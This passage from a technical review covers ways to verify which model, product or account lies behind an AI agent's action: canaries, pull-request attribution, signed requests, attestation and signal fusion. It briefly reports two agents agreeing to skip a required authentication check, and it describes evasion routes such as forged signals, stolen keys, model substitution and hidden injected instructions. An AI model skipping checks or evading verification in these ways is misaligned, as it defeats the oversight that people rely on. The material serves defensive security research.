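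A shift that affects every response is worse, because extra responses make the verifier more certain of the wrong answer. A different serving stack can cause such a shift, and so can a model that resembles the claimed one. Suppose a method wrongly accepts unseen models in 15% of audits, and the verifier runs three audits and follows the majority. If every unseen model passes 15% of the time and the audits are independent, the false acceptance rate falls to 6%. But if one model in four passes 60% of the time and the others never pass, the average rate is still 15%, and the majority vote raises it to 16%. In that case, a different kind of question, such as one about facts instead of random numbers, is more likely to help than a fourth audit.

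### Stopping early

A verifier can use fewer queries by checking the answers as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. IRIS instead fixes the number of queries before the audit begins.

The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The verifier multiplies the likelihood ratios of the answers one at a time and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit. In the earlier example, 5% of an honest service's answers are tells, compared with 21.5% if the supplier diverts 30% of requests. A tell therefore multiplies the odds of diversion by 4.3 (0.215 / 0.05), and an ordinary answer multiplies them by 0.83 (0.785 / 0.95).

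The verifier rejects the claim when the product reaches 95 and accepts it when the product falls to 0.05, so as to reject at most about 1% of honest services and miss about 5% of diverting ones. It would reject if the first four answers were all tells, and accept if the first 16 were all ordinary. On average, the test needs roughly 25 to 30 answers, while a fixed-length test needs 58 for the same error rates. Some audits will need more than 58 answers, so the verifier still has to set a maximum.

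The verifier can check the product of likelihood ratios after every answer because the product is one of Vovk and Wang's sequential e-values. If the service is honest, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how many questions the verifier asks. The verifier can't get the same saving by repeating an ordinary binomial test after every answer and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. Each test is another chance of a false alarm, so this procedure would reject well over 5% of honest services.

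This guarantee depends on the verifier knowing how often an honest service produces tells. If the true share is 8%, higher than the verifier assumed, the test gives each tell too much weight and rejects more honest services than planned. A verifier would also need to calibrate READER's scores before using them to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores aren't probabilities until they are calibrated separately for each number of responses.

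Early stopping also works badly against a supplier that changes its behaviour over time. If the supplier serves the genuine model to new customers and starts diverting requests a week later, a test that accepts the claim after 16 answers will miss the change. The customer could spread the same number of questions over several weeks instead.

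## Experiments that trace an agent's action to a product or an account

A verifier who has identified the model behind an action may still need to know which product used it and whose account paid for it. Researchers have tested ways to find both. On GitHub, a coding agent's writing style is usually enough to identify the product. To find the account, an investigator can plant markers for the agent to read and ask the model vendor to search its logs for them, but a search through thousands of sessions returns many false matches along with the right one.

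### Recognising coding agents by their pull requests

Programmers propose changes to a shared project through pull requests. Each contains a title, a description, the changed code, and one or more commits (saved steps, each with a short message). Some coding agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. But when a developer runs an agent on their own computer, the pull request appears under the developer's name, so the project's maintainers can't tell from the account which product was used.

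In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tried to identify which of five agents wrote a pull request, using a dataset of 33,580. OpenAI Codex wrote 21,793 of them, GitHub Copilot 4,967, Devin 4,822, Cursor 1,540 and Claude Code 458. The system uses each pull request's title and description, commit messages, added code, and 41 measurements of working habits, such as the number of commits and how evenly the change is spread across files.

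AgenTag combines its signals with a small neural network instead of multiplying probabilities or counting votes. Existing language models convert the text and code into lists of numbers, which AgenTag joins with the 41 measurements into one long list. The network learns to place pull requests from the same agent close together, and AgenTag attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest. Because the network receives all the signals at once, it can learn which ones carry the same information, so the method doesn't require them to be conditionally independent.

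Ghaleb reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pull requests attributed to an agent that the agent wrote, and recall is the share of the agent's pull requests that the system finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the average over the five agents, weighted by size, from a sample of at most 2,500 pull requests per agent. Ghaleb first removed the agents' names and signatures from the text.

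| Signals used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code | 0.589 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Working habits | 0.847 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| All text and working habits | 0.909 |
| All text, working habits and code | 0.907 |

The weighted score rises to 0.957 on the full collection, where Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and is easy to recognise. Weighting all five agents equally gives an average of 0.840.

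### Why the code adds so little

The code-only score of 0.589 is well above what guessing among five agents would achieve, so code does contain some information about the agent. But adding code to the text raises the score only from 0.890 to 0.892, even with the best method for representing code. Ghaleb attributes this to companies optimising their agents to produce conventional code, so that the agents differ more in how they describe a change than in how they write it. In studies of human programmers, by contrast, coding style has been the main clue.

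A weak signal improves a combination only if it is right in enough of the cases where the other signals are wrong. Code that confirms an obvious Codex pull request adds nothing to the score. Some of the information in the code was also already in the combination, since 32 of the 53 habit measurements that Ghaleb started with, before removing overlapping ones, describe the changed files or the code itself.

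The experiment may understate the value of code, because the language models read only the first 4,000 characters of each change and weren't trained for this task. Simple counts, such as the numbers of comments and functions, don't have that limitation, but they scored only 0.34 on their own. The result is convenient for project maintainers because the title and description arrive with the pull request, whereas collecting the code and commit messages takes extra requests.

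### When agents stop naming themselves

Coding agents often sign their work. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, and Devin links to its session. Ghaleb measured how much these markers help by deleting signature lines, links, vendor templates and any remaining mentions of the agent's name. The next table gives results for the full collection, using only the text of the pull requests and commits.

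| Agent | F1 with markers | F1 without markers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.009 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.014 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 | 0.067 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.093 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 | 0.271 |
| Weighted average | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.026 |

Codex and Copilot are almost as easy to identify without their names because their style already distinguishes them. Codex writes unusually short titles, descriptions and commit messages, and Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

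Claude Code loses about 30 times as much as Codex, partly because of how its pull requests were collected for the dataset. Copilot and Devin could be identified by their accounts, but Claude Code works under the developer's account, so its pull requests were found by searching for its signature. All 458 contain the co-author line. A test that reads this line is partly recovering the label, so Ghaleb treats 0.446 as the only fair estimate for Claude Code. The small number of examples also makes Claude Code harder to learn to identify.

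The dataset labels a pull request as Claude Code's only if it contains the signature line, so it can't show how often Claude Code's pull requests lack that line. A verifier therefore can't use the dataset to estimate how strongly a missing line counts against a claim that Claude Code was responsible.

The signature line appears in all 458 Claude Code pull requests and 0.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 500. A plain text search for it would find all 458 and wrongly pick up about 66 others, for an F1 of 0.93. AgenTag, given the same line along with the rest of the text, scores only 0.717. Combining a nearly decisive identifier with hundreds of numbers that describe the whole text seems to weaken its effect. A verifier would do better to check for the signature separately and rely on style when the signature is missing or might be forged.

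*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes a set of separate checks of this kind. For agents with vendor-controlled accounts, the researchers accept either the account or a distinctive text signature. For agents such as Claude Code that may use a person's account, they require the text signature. They record branch names that begin with "codex/" or "cursor/" but never accept them alone, because users can choose those names. Only 98 of 4,141,107 reviews matched more than one agent, usually because one agent had quoted another's signature. The rules therefore rarely conflict, but this count would not reveal forged signatures, because a review with a forged signature would match only one agent.

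Signatures can also distort other signals. Removing signature lines cuts the share of commit messages with more than one line from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. A verifier who treated Devin's signature and a multi-line message as independent signals would count the signature twice. In an earlier study of the same five agents, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) reached an F1 of 97.2% and found multi-line commit patterns to be the most important clue to Codex. If signature lines remained in those messages, that clue may partly have measured whether the other agents signed their work.

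### Later work, new agents and doubtful labels

AgenTag does worse on pull requests that differ from its training data. When Ghaleb trained it on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the latest 30%, the average F1 across agents, weighted equally, fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and Claude Code's F1 fell to 0.43. Testing on projects absent from the training data gave an average of 0.738. Codex and Copilot may remain recognisable for longer than the others, but the dataset covers only about seven months.

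To test AgenTag on agents it had never seen, Ghaleb left out one of the five agents at a time and checked whether its pull requests looked unfamiliar. A pull request from a known agent looked more familiar than one from the missing agent 84% of the time, which is good enough to choose cases for a person to review. With ten labelled examples of the missing agent, the system could classify it alongside the other four, with an F1 of 0.674 across all five.

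Mislabelled pull requests make the error rates harder to measure. The dataset also contains 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, but 334 of them (5%) contain explicit signs of an AI agent. A version of AgenTag that separates humans from agents gave 87 of the "human" pull requests a probability above 90% of being AI-written. About 39% of those 87 contained such signs, which Ghaleb had hidden from the system. A verifier who trusted the labels would count the correct detections in that 39% as false acceptances.

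### Planting canaries to find the account

Recognising the product doesn't help much to identify the account when thousands of customers use that product. If two accounts run the same model, a fingerprint of the model is equally likely to appear under either, so its likelihood ratio is 1 however many samples are collected.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues therefore mark what the agent reads instead of studying what it writes. An agent that relies on a vendor's model has to send the marked content to that vendor, whose logs connect each session to an account. The protocol has four steps.

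1. An authority, meaning an investigator with permission to run the search, draws up a list of n possible canaries. It picks k of them at random and keeps the selection secret.
2. The authority places the k canaries in content that the agent will read and records the time.
3. The authority asks each participating vendor to search the sessions that were active around that time.
4. The vendor counts how many of the k canaries it detects in each session's inputs and lists the sessions with at least m.

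The vendor does the searching, so the authority doesn't have to read unrelated customers' conversations. The vendor can act on the list, for example by warning an account holder, or pass it to the authority.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as a made-up case number. A long random string almost never appears by chance, so one match can be enough. But an agent's normal processing can alter or remove the string. A voice agent may transcribe the number incorrectly, a browsing agent may drop the part of the page that contains it, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary that omits it.

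Chocron and colleagues also use semantic canaries, properties of meaning or style such as a caller sounding angry or a web page looking like the site of a small local business. They can survive a summary, but they are common in unrelated sessions, so the vendor has to look for a combination. Choosing k = 5 of 30 candidates gives 142,506 possible combinations. The researchers estimated how often each candidate occurs in 500 ordinary texts and discarded the very rare and very common candidates.

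Planting a canary is easy if the agent answers messages, because the authority can write to it. If the agent chooses which pages to visit, the authority has to guess which ones and arrange to be alerted when the agent reads one, because a canary the agent never reads provides no evidence.

### How many canaries should match?

The value of m determines the balance between missed sessions and false matches. Chocron and colleagues tested k = 5 on conversations and web pages. They used a language model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn conversations, and used about 180,000 of these as unmarked examples. For the web test, they planted canaries in 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the two percentages before it.

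| Content | Matches required (m) | Marked sessions recovered | Unrelated sessions matched | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 64 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 43 |

On web pages, requiring all five canaries removes about four fifths of the false matches but raises the share of missed sessions from 3.1% to 13.7%. The trade-off between false matches and missed sessions is better for conversations. If the canaries appeared independently, a false match rate of 1.5% would mean each appears in about 12% of unrelated conversations. For web pages, the same calculation gives 42% to 46%. An unrelated page could easily be a shop's catalogue that has many navigation links and mentions health.

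The web results also suggest that the detector's misses aren't independent. It finds all five canaries on 86.3% of pages. If the misses were independent and each canary were equally easy to find, it would find each one about 97.1% of the time and at least four on 99.2% of pages. It actually finds at least four on 96.9%, so some pages probably lose several canaries together. A vendor who applied the binomial formula for m-of-n rules to a four-of-five threshold would expect to miss fewer than 1% of pages but would miss about 3%.

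False match rates also depend on the list of canaries, so a vendor can't assume that a rate measured with one list holds for another. The first version of the paper used properties of page layout, again with k = 5, and found practically no false matches among about 7,000 pages once m was 2 or more. The revised version mostly uses the subject or purpose of a page.

In a third test, an agent attempted 15 practice hacking challenges. With k = 7 and m = 5, the vendor's search recovered all the marked sessions and wrongly matched 3.8% of the unmarked ones. The researchers picked this setting after comparing eight. The strictest setting wrongly matched 0.1% of the unmarked sessions but recovered only 72% of the marked ones.

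Deliberate rewriting of an agent's inputs lowers recovery in all three settings, most of all in conversations.

### Searching ten thousand sessions

A false match rate of 1.5% sounds low until the vendor applies it to a busy service. Suppose the search window contains 10,000 unrelated sessions and the one responsible. With the conversation test, the vendor should expect

10,000 × 0.015 = 150 false matches

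and a 96.4% chance of finding the right session. A match picked at random from the list would be the right one less than 1% of the time. The same search on web pages gives about 1,060 false matches with m = 4 and 200 with m = 5.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The prior odds that any one session is responsible are 1 to 10,000, and a match multiplies them by 64, giving odds of about 1 to 156. A second, independent signal would need a likelihood ratio above 156 to raise the probability that the session is responsible above 50%.

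Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, like the alerts from an intrusion-detection system. A vendor that suspended every account on the list would cut off about 150 innocent customers to stop one abuser.

The authority could repeat the test with a new random set of canaries. The next table assumes that every unrelated session belongs to a different account, that all the accounts are active during every test, and that their false matches are independent.

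| Tests passed | Chance that the responsible account passes | Innocent accounts that pass | Chance that an account on the list is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.4% | 150 | 0.6% |
| Two | 92.9% | 2.25 | 29% |
| Three | 89.6% | 0.03 | 96% |

In practice, false matches will often recur because some innocent accounts regularly do work that resembles the canaries. For example, a company that runs a complaints line hears from angry callers every day. If 50 of the 150 innocent accounts match half the time for this reason, about 25 of those 50 will also pass the second test.

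A different kind of evidence is less likely to share these errors. The authority could plant a random string next to the semantic canaries. If the string appears unchanged in a session's logs, that session almost certainly read the content. Ordinary processing often removes the string, so its absence is only weak evidence that a session didn't read the content, and the authority can still use the list from the semantic search. The vendor could also check whether the model in a listed session ordered the action that the victim recorded.

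With a narrower window containing 1,000 unrelated sessions, the vendor should expect only 15 false matches, but delays and badly synchronised clocks can push the responsible session outside that window. Asking more vendors adds false matches, and five vendors with 10,000 sessions each would return about 750. If the agent uses a model hosted by its operator or by a company that isn't taking part, every match is false.

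### Gaps in the canary experiments

Qwen 2.5-7B both wrote the synthetic conversations and inserted the canaries. Real customers change the subject, send fragments and mix languages, so the natural frequency of the canaries and the detector's accuracy could both differ in real conversations. The web experiment's data is more realistic because its pages came from a public web crawl.

Inserting canaries can also make a text longer, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given property. The study has no unmarked texts of matching length, so it can't separate the effect of the canaries from the effect of length. A better control would have a model rewrite unmarked sessions to the same length without adding the chosen properties. If the detector found more canaries in the rewritten sessions than in the originals, part of its apparent success would come from the rewriting.

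The hacking test measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions. Even if the sessions are independent, an observed rate of 3.8% in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%, or about 200 to 800 false matches in a window of 10,000 sessions. The sessions also covered just 15 challenges, so they are less varied than 150 real intrusions would be.

### Finding one agent among several

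When several agents contribute to one answer, knowing the account may not reveal which of them made a mistake. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify that agent from the text alone. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely its model is to choose each token. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent.

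A single token is very weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over a stretch of text. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging 100 scores reduces it to a tenth. The auditor then treats places where the best-matching agent's lead changes as possible boundaries between agents. A longer stretch gives a less noisy score but makes it harder to locate a boundary exactly.

With four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. A method that used only similarities in the text and assumed that the speaker rarely changes assigned 73% to 77% correctly. The keys therefore helped, although the agents' ordinary writing already contained much of the information.

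The gain is smaller when the aim is to find out which agent caused a failure. In one test, a method that reads the whole transcript named the right agent in 54% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 4% after Nian and colleagues deleted the agents' names, and rose to 24% when the names were recovered from the keys. Deciding whose mistake mattered is a separate problem that is difficult even with correct names.

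The method also requires every agent to use its key. Nian and colleagues don't test forged signals, and they note that heavy rewriting weakens genuine ones. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) says it is an open question how reliable watermarks in an agent's behaviour are when conditions change.

Logs can help more than marks in the text if they survive and connect one agent's work to the next. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compares the ordinary records of three systems for communication between agents with fuller records that also follow each request and result from agent to agent. With the fuller records, the F1 score for identifying the agent behind a problem rose from 20% to 100% in A2A, from 0% to 93.9% in ANP and from 69% to 92.6% in BCS. ANP's ordinary records scored zero because they left out the links needed to identify the responsible agent.

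## Identifiers and attestation: designs, simulations and forged signals

A valid signature is very hard to forge without the key, but it proves only part of a claim about who acted. Some designs therefore run several checks and refuse a request that fails any of them. Others use one signature to tie together the key, the model and the action. Both work well against an impostor who has no key, but if the impostor has stolen one, the result depends heavily on how the verifier combines its signals.

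### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, the scheme behind ChatGPT's signed requests, is still a draft. Meunier (2025) announced its first two documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has since taken over the work. Its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), replaced Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), which they last revised in August. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026.

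The scheme has four steps.

1. The company that runs a bot creates a private and a public key, and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its website.
2. The bot signs parts of each request with the private key and adds a Signature-Agent header that says where to find the directory.
3. The ticket seller's server fetches the public key and checks the signature and its expiry time.
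4. The seller decides whether to trust the website that published the key.

Anyone with a website can publish a key and send validly signed requests, so a seller who checks only that the signature is valid will accept an impostor who signs with their own key.

The newsletter TinyFish points out that the sender chooses which parts of the request to sign. A seller who cares about the number of seats should therefore refuse orders whose signature doesn't cover it. The signature also doesn't prove that the request is new, because someone who obtains a copy may be able to resend it before the signature expires. A nonce, a number the sender uses only once, lets the server recognise the repeat. Cloudflare's check doesn't validate nonces, according to *web-bot-auth*, but the company recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. The signed OpenAI request described earlier was valid for an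 hour.

A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), lets bots publish a card with their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card would give the seller more information, but the bot's operator writes it. Otsuka and colleagues note the same weakness in the agent cards of Google's A2A protocol, where no third party confirms which model an agent runs or how it behaves.

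### Delegated credentials

A signed request doesn't show that a customer asked for the tickets, but a delegated credential can provide evidence that one did. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method based on OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another.

1. The customer logs in and approves the agent's access.
2. The agent sends an authorisation server its own credential and the customer's token, a piece of data that represents the approval.
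3. The server issues a new token that names the customer and the agent in separate fields and lists what the agent may do.
4. The seller checks the token and compares the order with the permissions.

If the check succeeds, the seller knows that the server authorised this agent to act for this customer, but not which model chose the seats or whether the customer wanted them. A hidden instruction on a web page could lead an authorised agent to buy the wrong tickets.

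Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. Proof-of-possession tokens prevent this by requiring the agent to use its private key to sign details of each request, such as the address, the time and a nonce. A thief then needs the key as well as the token.

Delegation is harder to verify when one agent passes the task to another. Each step should narrow the permissions or leave them unchanged, so an agent with a spending limit of $400 shouldn't be able to give its helper a limit of $600. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace the authorisation back to the original person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so they can't always check whether one step allows more than the one before.

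### Hardware attestation

Neither a signed request nor a delegated credential shows which model is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains that hardware attestation can help. Recent Intel, AMD and Arm designs can isolate a virtual machine, a software version of a computer, from the rest of the physical machine.

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software in the virtual machine, which can include the agent and the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes.
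2. The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved value.
4. The seller, or whoever else relies on the result, decides what to do with it.

Attestation proves that genuine hardware loaded the approved software. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws, or that the agent will behave as expected, because a model's actions depend on what it reads while it runs. It also doesn't identify the customer. To check that the model is GPT-5.6 Sol, the seller would also need an approved hash from OpenAI or someone else who has the weights.

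An agent may also load tools after the measurement. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the list of tools at the start of a session and including it in the measurement. They acknowledge that individually harmless tools may be dangerous together, such as one that reads private files and another that sends messages.

The program that checks these proofs should be separate from the language model. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a test in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers who ran the test thought the model had treated the policy as negotiable.

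### Binding the signals together

A verifier can check these proofs separately and combine the results in a score. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose such a score for the risk of an agent's request, which combines four weighted ratings: how sensitive the data is, whether the action can be undone, how much the action differs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the assigned task. A good rating on one can make up for a poor rating on another. They haven't tested the score, and they describe its weights as provisional.

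Even with better weights, scoring can fail because genuine proofs may come from different systems. Suppose an impostor runs a cheap model on one computer and the approved model on another. The first computer places a signed order, and the second provides a valid attestation. If the seller checks the order and the attestation separately, both pass, even though the approved model had nothing to do with the order.

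Binding the proofs prevents this mismatch. The isolated machine creates a private key that never leaves it. The processor then signs a report containing the hash of the model and the matching public key, and the machine signs the order with the private key. The seller can use the public key to check the order's signature and the report to link that key to the model. An attestation from another computer would fail this check because it contains a different public key.

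Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a research design, the Trusted Agent Platform, that uses this approach for several agents in one isolated machine. It combines the agents' measurements into one identity and extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model. For each action, it also creates a record that links the output to the identity, the input and the policy decision that allowed the action.

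Bound proofs pass or fail together, so the verifier should count them as one signal. Binding can also make an accidental failure destroy more evidence. If a proxy changes a signed part of an order, the seller loses the evidence of both which model produced the order and who sent it.

Two signatures on the same document can prove different things. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes Rossoctl, a system for managing agents that can check an agent card in two ways. One signature shows which software pipeline produced the card, and the other check shows that the card matches the program now serving it. An attacker who replaces a stored card could pass the second check but not the first.

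Even in strict mode, Rossoctl accepts a card that has no pipeline signature, though it blocks one whose signature is invalid. Red Hat explains that this lets teams adopt signing at different times. However, an attacker who can replace a card could leave the signature out. An organisation could reduce this risk by recording which agents sign their cards and rejecting unsigned cards from those agents.

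### A simulation in which any check can refuse

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a system that applies an AND rule to requests between organisations. Any of four groups of checks can block a request or an action.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent signs the request with its private key. |
| Trust | A recognised organisation has issued a current certificate for that key and has authority over the agent named in it. |
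| Attestation | The model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) match the approved versions. |
| Policy | Each database action follows rules on writing to other organisations' records, repeating transactions and exporting data in bulk. |

A fifth part of the system keeps a signed log but doesn't block anything.

The researchers simulated eight organisations with five agents each, and used two of the organisations for the security tests. They tried 14 attacks in five wordings on five language models, repeating each test three times, which gave 75 trials for most attacks. Five language models then judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

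| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate that no recognised authority signed | 53% | 100% |
| Different model substituted | 0% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% |
| Old transaction repeated | 15% | 75% |
| Instruction hidden in data | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% |
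| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The model substitution attack shows why an explicit check is useful. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work it was given, so nothing in its behaviour stopped the attack. In other attacks, the models often refused harmful requests on their own, which is why the first column isn't all zeros.

The overall 84% is a poor estimate of how well the system detects impostors. In several of the attacks that got through, a genuine agent with valid credentials did something it shouldn't have. The average also includes some results that Nguyen and Husain inferred rather than tested. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that none of the checks targeted varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, so small changes in the table mean little.

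An AND rule is likely to reject genuine requests more often. Nguyen and Husain tested this only indirectly, by running six ordinary tasks 15 times each. The agents completed 82 of 90 runs without the checks and 83 with them. This suggests that the checks didn't interfere much with normal work, but it doesn't measure the false rejection rate, because agents can also fail tasks for other reasons.

The test also left out the most likely causes of false rejections. A company might update its model before it updates the approved record, or change the system prompt's hash by correcting a typo. The system would then refuse every request to that agent until someone fixed the record. In the simulation, genuine agents always had working keys and matching records, so repeating the same six tasks more times wouldn't reveal these failures.

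The experiment also didn't measure what happens if someone steals a private key. Nguyen and Husain state that the system can't detect this by itself and relies on the organisation to revoke the key. The attestation check is weaker than hardware attestation because it relies on what the agent's own computer reports. An attacker who controls that computer could use its key and falsify the report about which model the agent runs. The identity, trust and attestation checks would then all pass, because all three depend on that computer being secure.

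### Linking behaviour to a key

Ramil and colleagues propose a four-layer scheme called ABCD, which combines a fingerprint with cryptographic proof without using special hardware.

- A, the algorithmic layer, records a hash of the model.
- B, the behavioural layer, measures things like response time and how often the agent refuses requests.
- C, the cryptographic layer, gives the agent an identifier derived from its public key.
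- D, the delegation layer, records who owns the agent and what it may do.

The agent registers its key and a hash of its model on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Anyone can then check that the agent holds the right key, but outsiders cannot check the hash against the running model because the weights are private. The scheme therefore checks the agent's behaviour for signs that someone has replaced the model.

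In the paper's example, a trading agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if a response time differs from the average by more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds), so 280 milliseconds triggers an alert and 230 doesn't.

Ramil and colleagues prove that the system detects any replacement that changes at least one measured behaviour by more than the allowed amount. The proof doesn't establish how often real replacements do this, and the paper contains no experiment. A replacement that stays within every limit would pass with the original key and registered hash. In this respect the binding is weaker than in the hardware design, where the signed report includes a measurement of the model the machine loaded.

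The paper recommends measuring more kinds of behaviour to make evasion harder. But this is another AND rule: an agent has to stay within every limit, so each extra measurement adds another chance of a false alarm. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations give a false alarm 0.27% of the time with one measurement, 2.1% with eight, and 12.6% with fifty. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary network delays can also cause false alarms.

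### Layered marks on images and video

Images and videos can carry evidence of their origin after they leave the AI system that made them. C2PA, an industry standard that Otsuka and colleagues describe, attaches a signed record of which model produced or changed a file and what edits followed. OpenAI adds such records to images from DALL·E 3.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from August 2026. As of April, the EU's AI Office was still developing a code of practice on how to comply. China already requires both a visible label and machine-readable data that identifies the system.

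A second layer is useful because people can lose the first by accident. A screenshot doesn't keep the signed record attached to the original image file, but a watermark in the image may survive. Suppose the record survives in 50% of shared images and a detector finds the watermark in 80%. If the losses are independent, at least one mark remains in 90% of images, but both remain in only 40%. An OR rule, which accepts either mark, therefore finds many more AI-generated images than a rule that requires both. It is also easier to deceive, because someone can pass off a real photograph as AI-generated by forging only one mark. A verifier who uses an OR rule to find possible AI images should require stronger evidence before naming the company that made them.

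### When an impostor can forge one signal

The ticket seller's earlier error rates are based on ordinary impostors. If an impostor can forge a signal at will, that signal's false acceptance rate becomes 100%. For the next table, we assume that the other signals work as before and remain independent.

| What the impostor can forge or has stolen | AND | 2-of-3 | Attestation and at least one other | OR |
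|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.1% | 10.9% | 1% | 100% |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.3% | 30.7% | 1% | 100% |
| Attestation key | 3% | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Identifier and fingerprint | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Identifier and attestation key | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For example, an impostor with a stolen attestation key has a 30% chance of passing the identifier check and a 10% chance of passing the fingerprint check. The impostor must pass both under the AND rule, which happens 3% of the time, but needs to pass at least one under the 2-of-3 rule, which happens 37% of the time.

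If an impostor can forge one signal, a rule that requires m of n signals to pass becomes an easier rule that requires m − 1 of the remaining n − 1. This matters a lot with three signals, because a 2-of-3 rule then accepts a false claim if either of the other two signals passes. A larger group can be more resilient. If ten independent signals each accept 10% of false claims, a rule requiring five passes accepts 0.16% of false claims when no signal is forged, 0.8% when the impostor can forge one, and 15% when they can forge three.

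Requiring the attestation and at least one other signal works well as long as the key is safe. Even an impostor who can forge both the name and the behaviour gets through only 1% of the time. If the key is stolen, the false acceptance rate rises from 0.37% to 37%. The AND rule is safer in that case, but with it the seller rejects 31.6% of genuine requests instead of 20.4%.

The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because someone who has stolen a key can also copy the agent's name. The fingerprint is then the only signal that can stop the impostor from getting the tickets. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have shown AI fingerprints can be imitated too.

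### What happens when someone forges a biometric

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), tested what happens when an impostor forges only one trait to deceive a system that uses both face and fingerprint recognition. Biometrics researchers had assumed that such systems were hard to deceive because an impostor would have to forge both. The simulated impostor presented a perfect copy of another person's fingerprint but used their own face. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, report that false acceptances increased dramatically under both a weighted sum and the product of likelihood ratios.

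This is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The likelihood ratio gives the best trade-off for the kinds of genuine and false claims that the verifier has measured. If the measurements come only from ordinary impostors, the rule treats an excellent fingerprint match as very strong evidence, which can outweigh a face that doesn't match.

Akhtar and colleagues then asked what happens with an imperfect forgery. They used a number α for its strength, where 0 means that it works no better than the impostor's own fingerprint and 1 means that it works as well as the genuine one. With bell-shaped score distributions, the average forged score is

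α × average genuine score + (1 − α) × average impostor score

and the standard deviation follows the same formula. They applied this model to face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. They set the threshold using ordinary impostors, then replaced one of the impostors' two scores with a simulated forgery. The likelihood-ratio rule could be highly vulnerable even to weak forgeries. These were simulated scores, so the study doesn't show how strong a forgery someone could make in practice.

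A calculation shows how a weak forgery can do so much damage. Suppose two independent tests have bell-shaped scores, and on each test the average genuine score is three standard deviations above the average impostor score. The thresholds below are set so that each rule accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors. Adding the scores is equivalent to the product rule here because both tests have the same spread and separation.

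| Rule | Genuine claims rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | One score forged, α = 0.5 | One score forged, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 12.5% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| Require both tests to pass | 23.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% |

A seller who adds the two scores rejects about half as many honest users as one who requires both tests to pass. But if an impostor forges one score perfectly, the seller who adds the scores accepts the impostor six times as often. Even a half-strength forgery increases false acceptances about twentyfold when the seller adds the scores.

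Combining signals can be less secure than relying on one. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that combined systems generally resisted forgery better than single ones, but not always. The ticket seller's signals are an example of an exception. An impostor who can forge the fingerprint passes a check of the attestation alone 1% of the time, but passes the 2-of-3 check 30.7% of the time, because the two weaker signals are enough to pass without the attestation.

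### Including the chance of forgery

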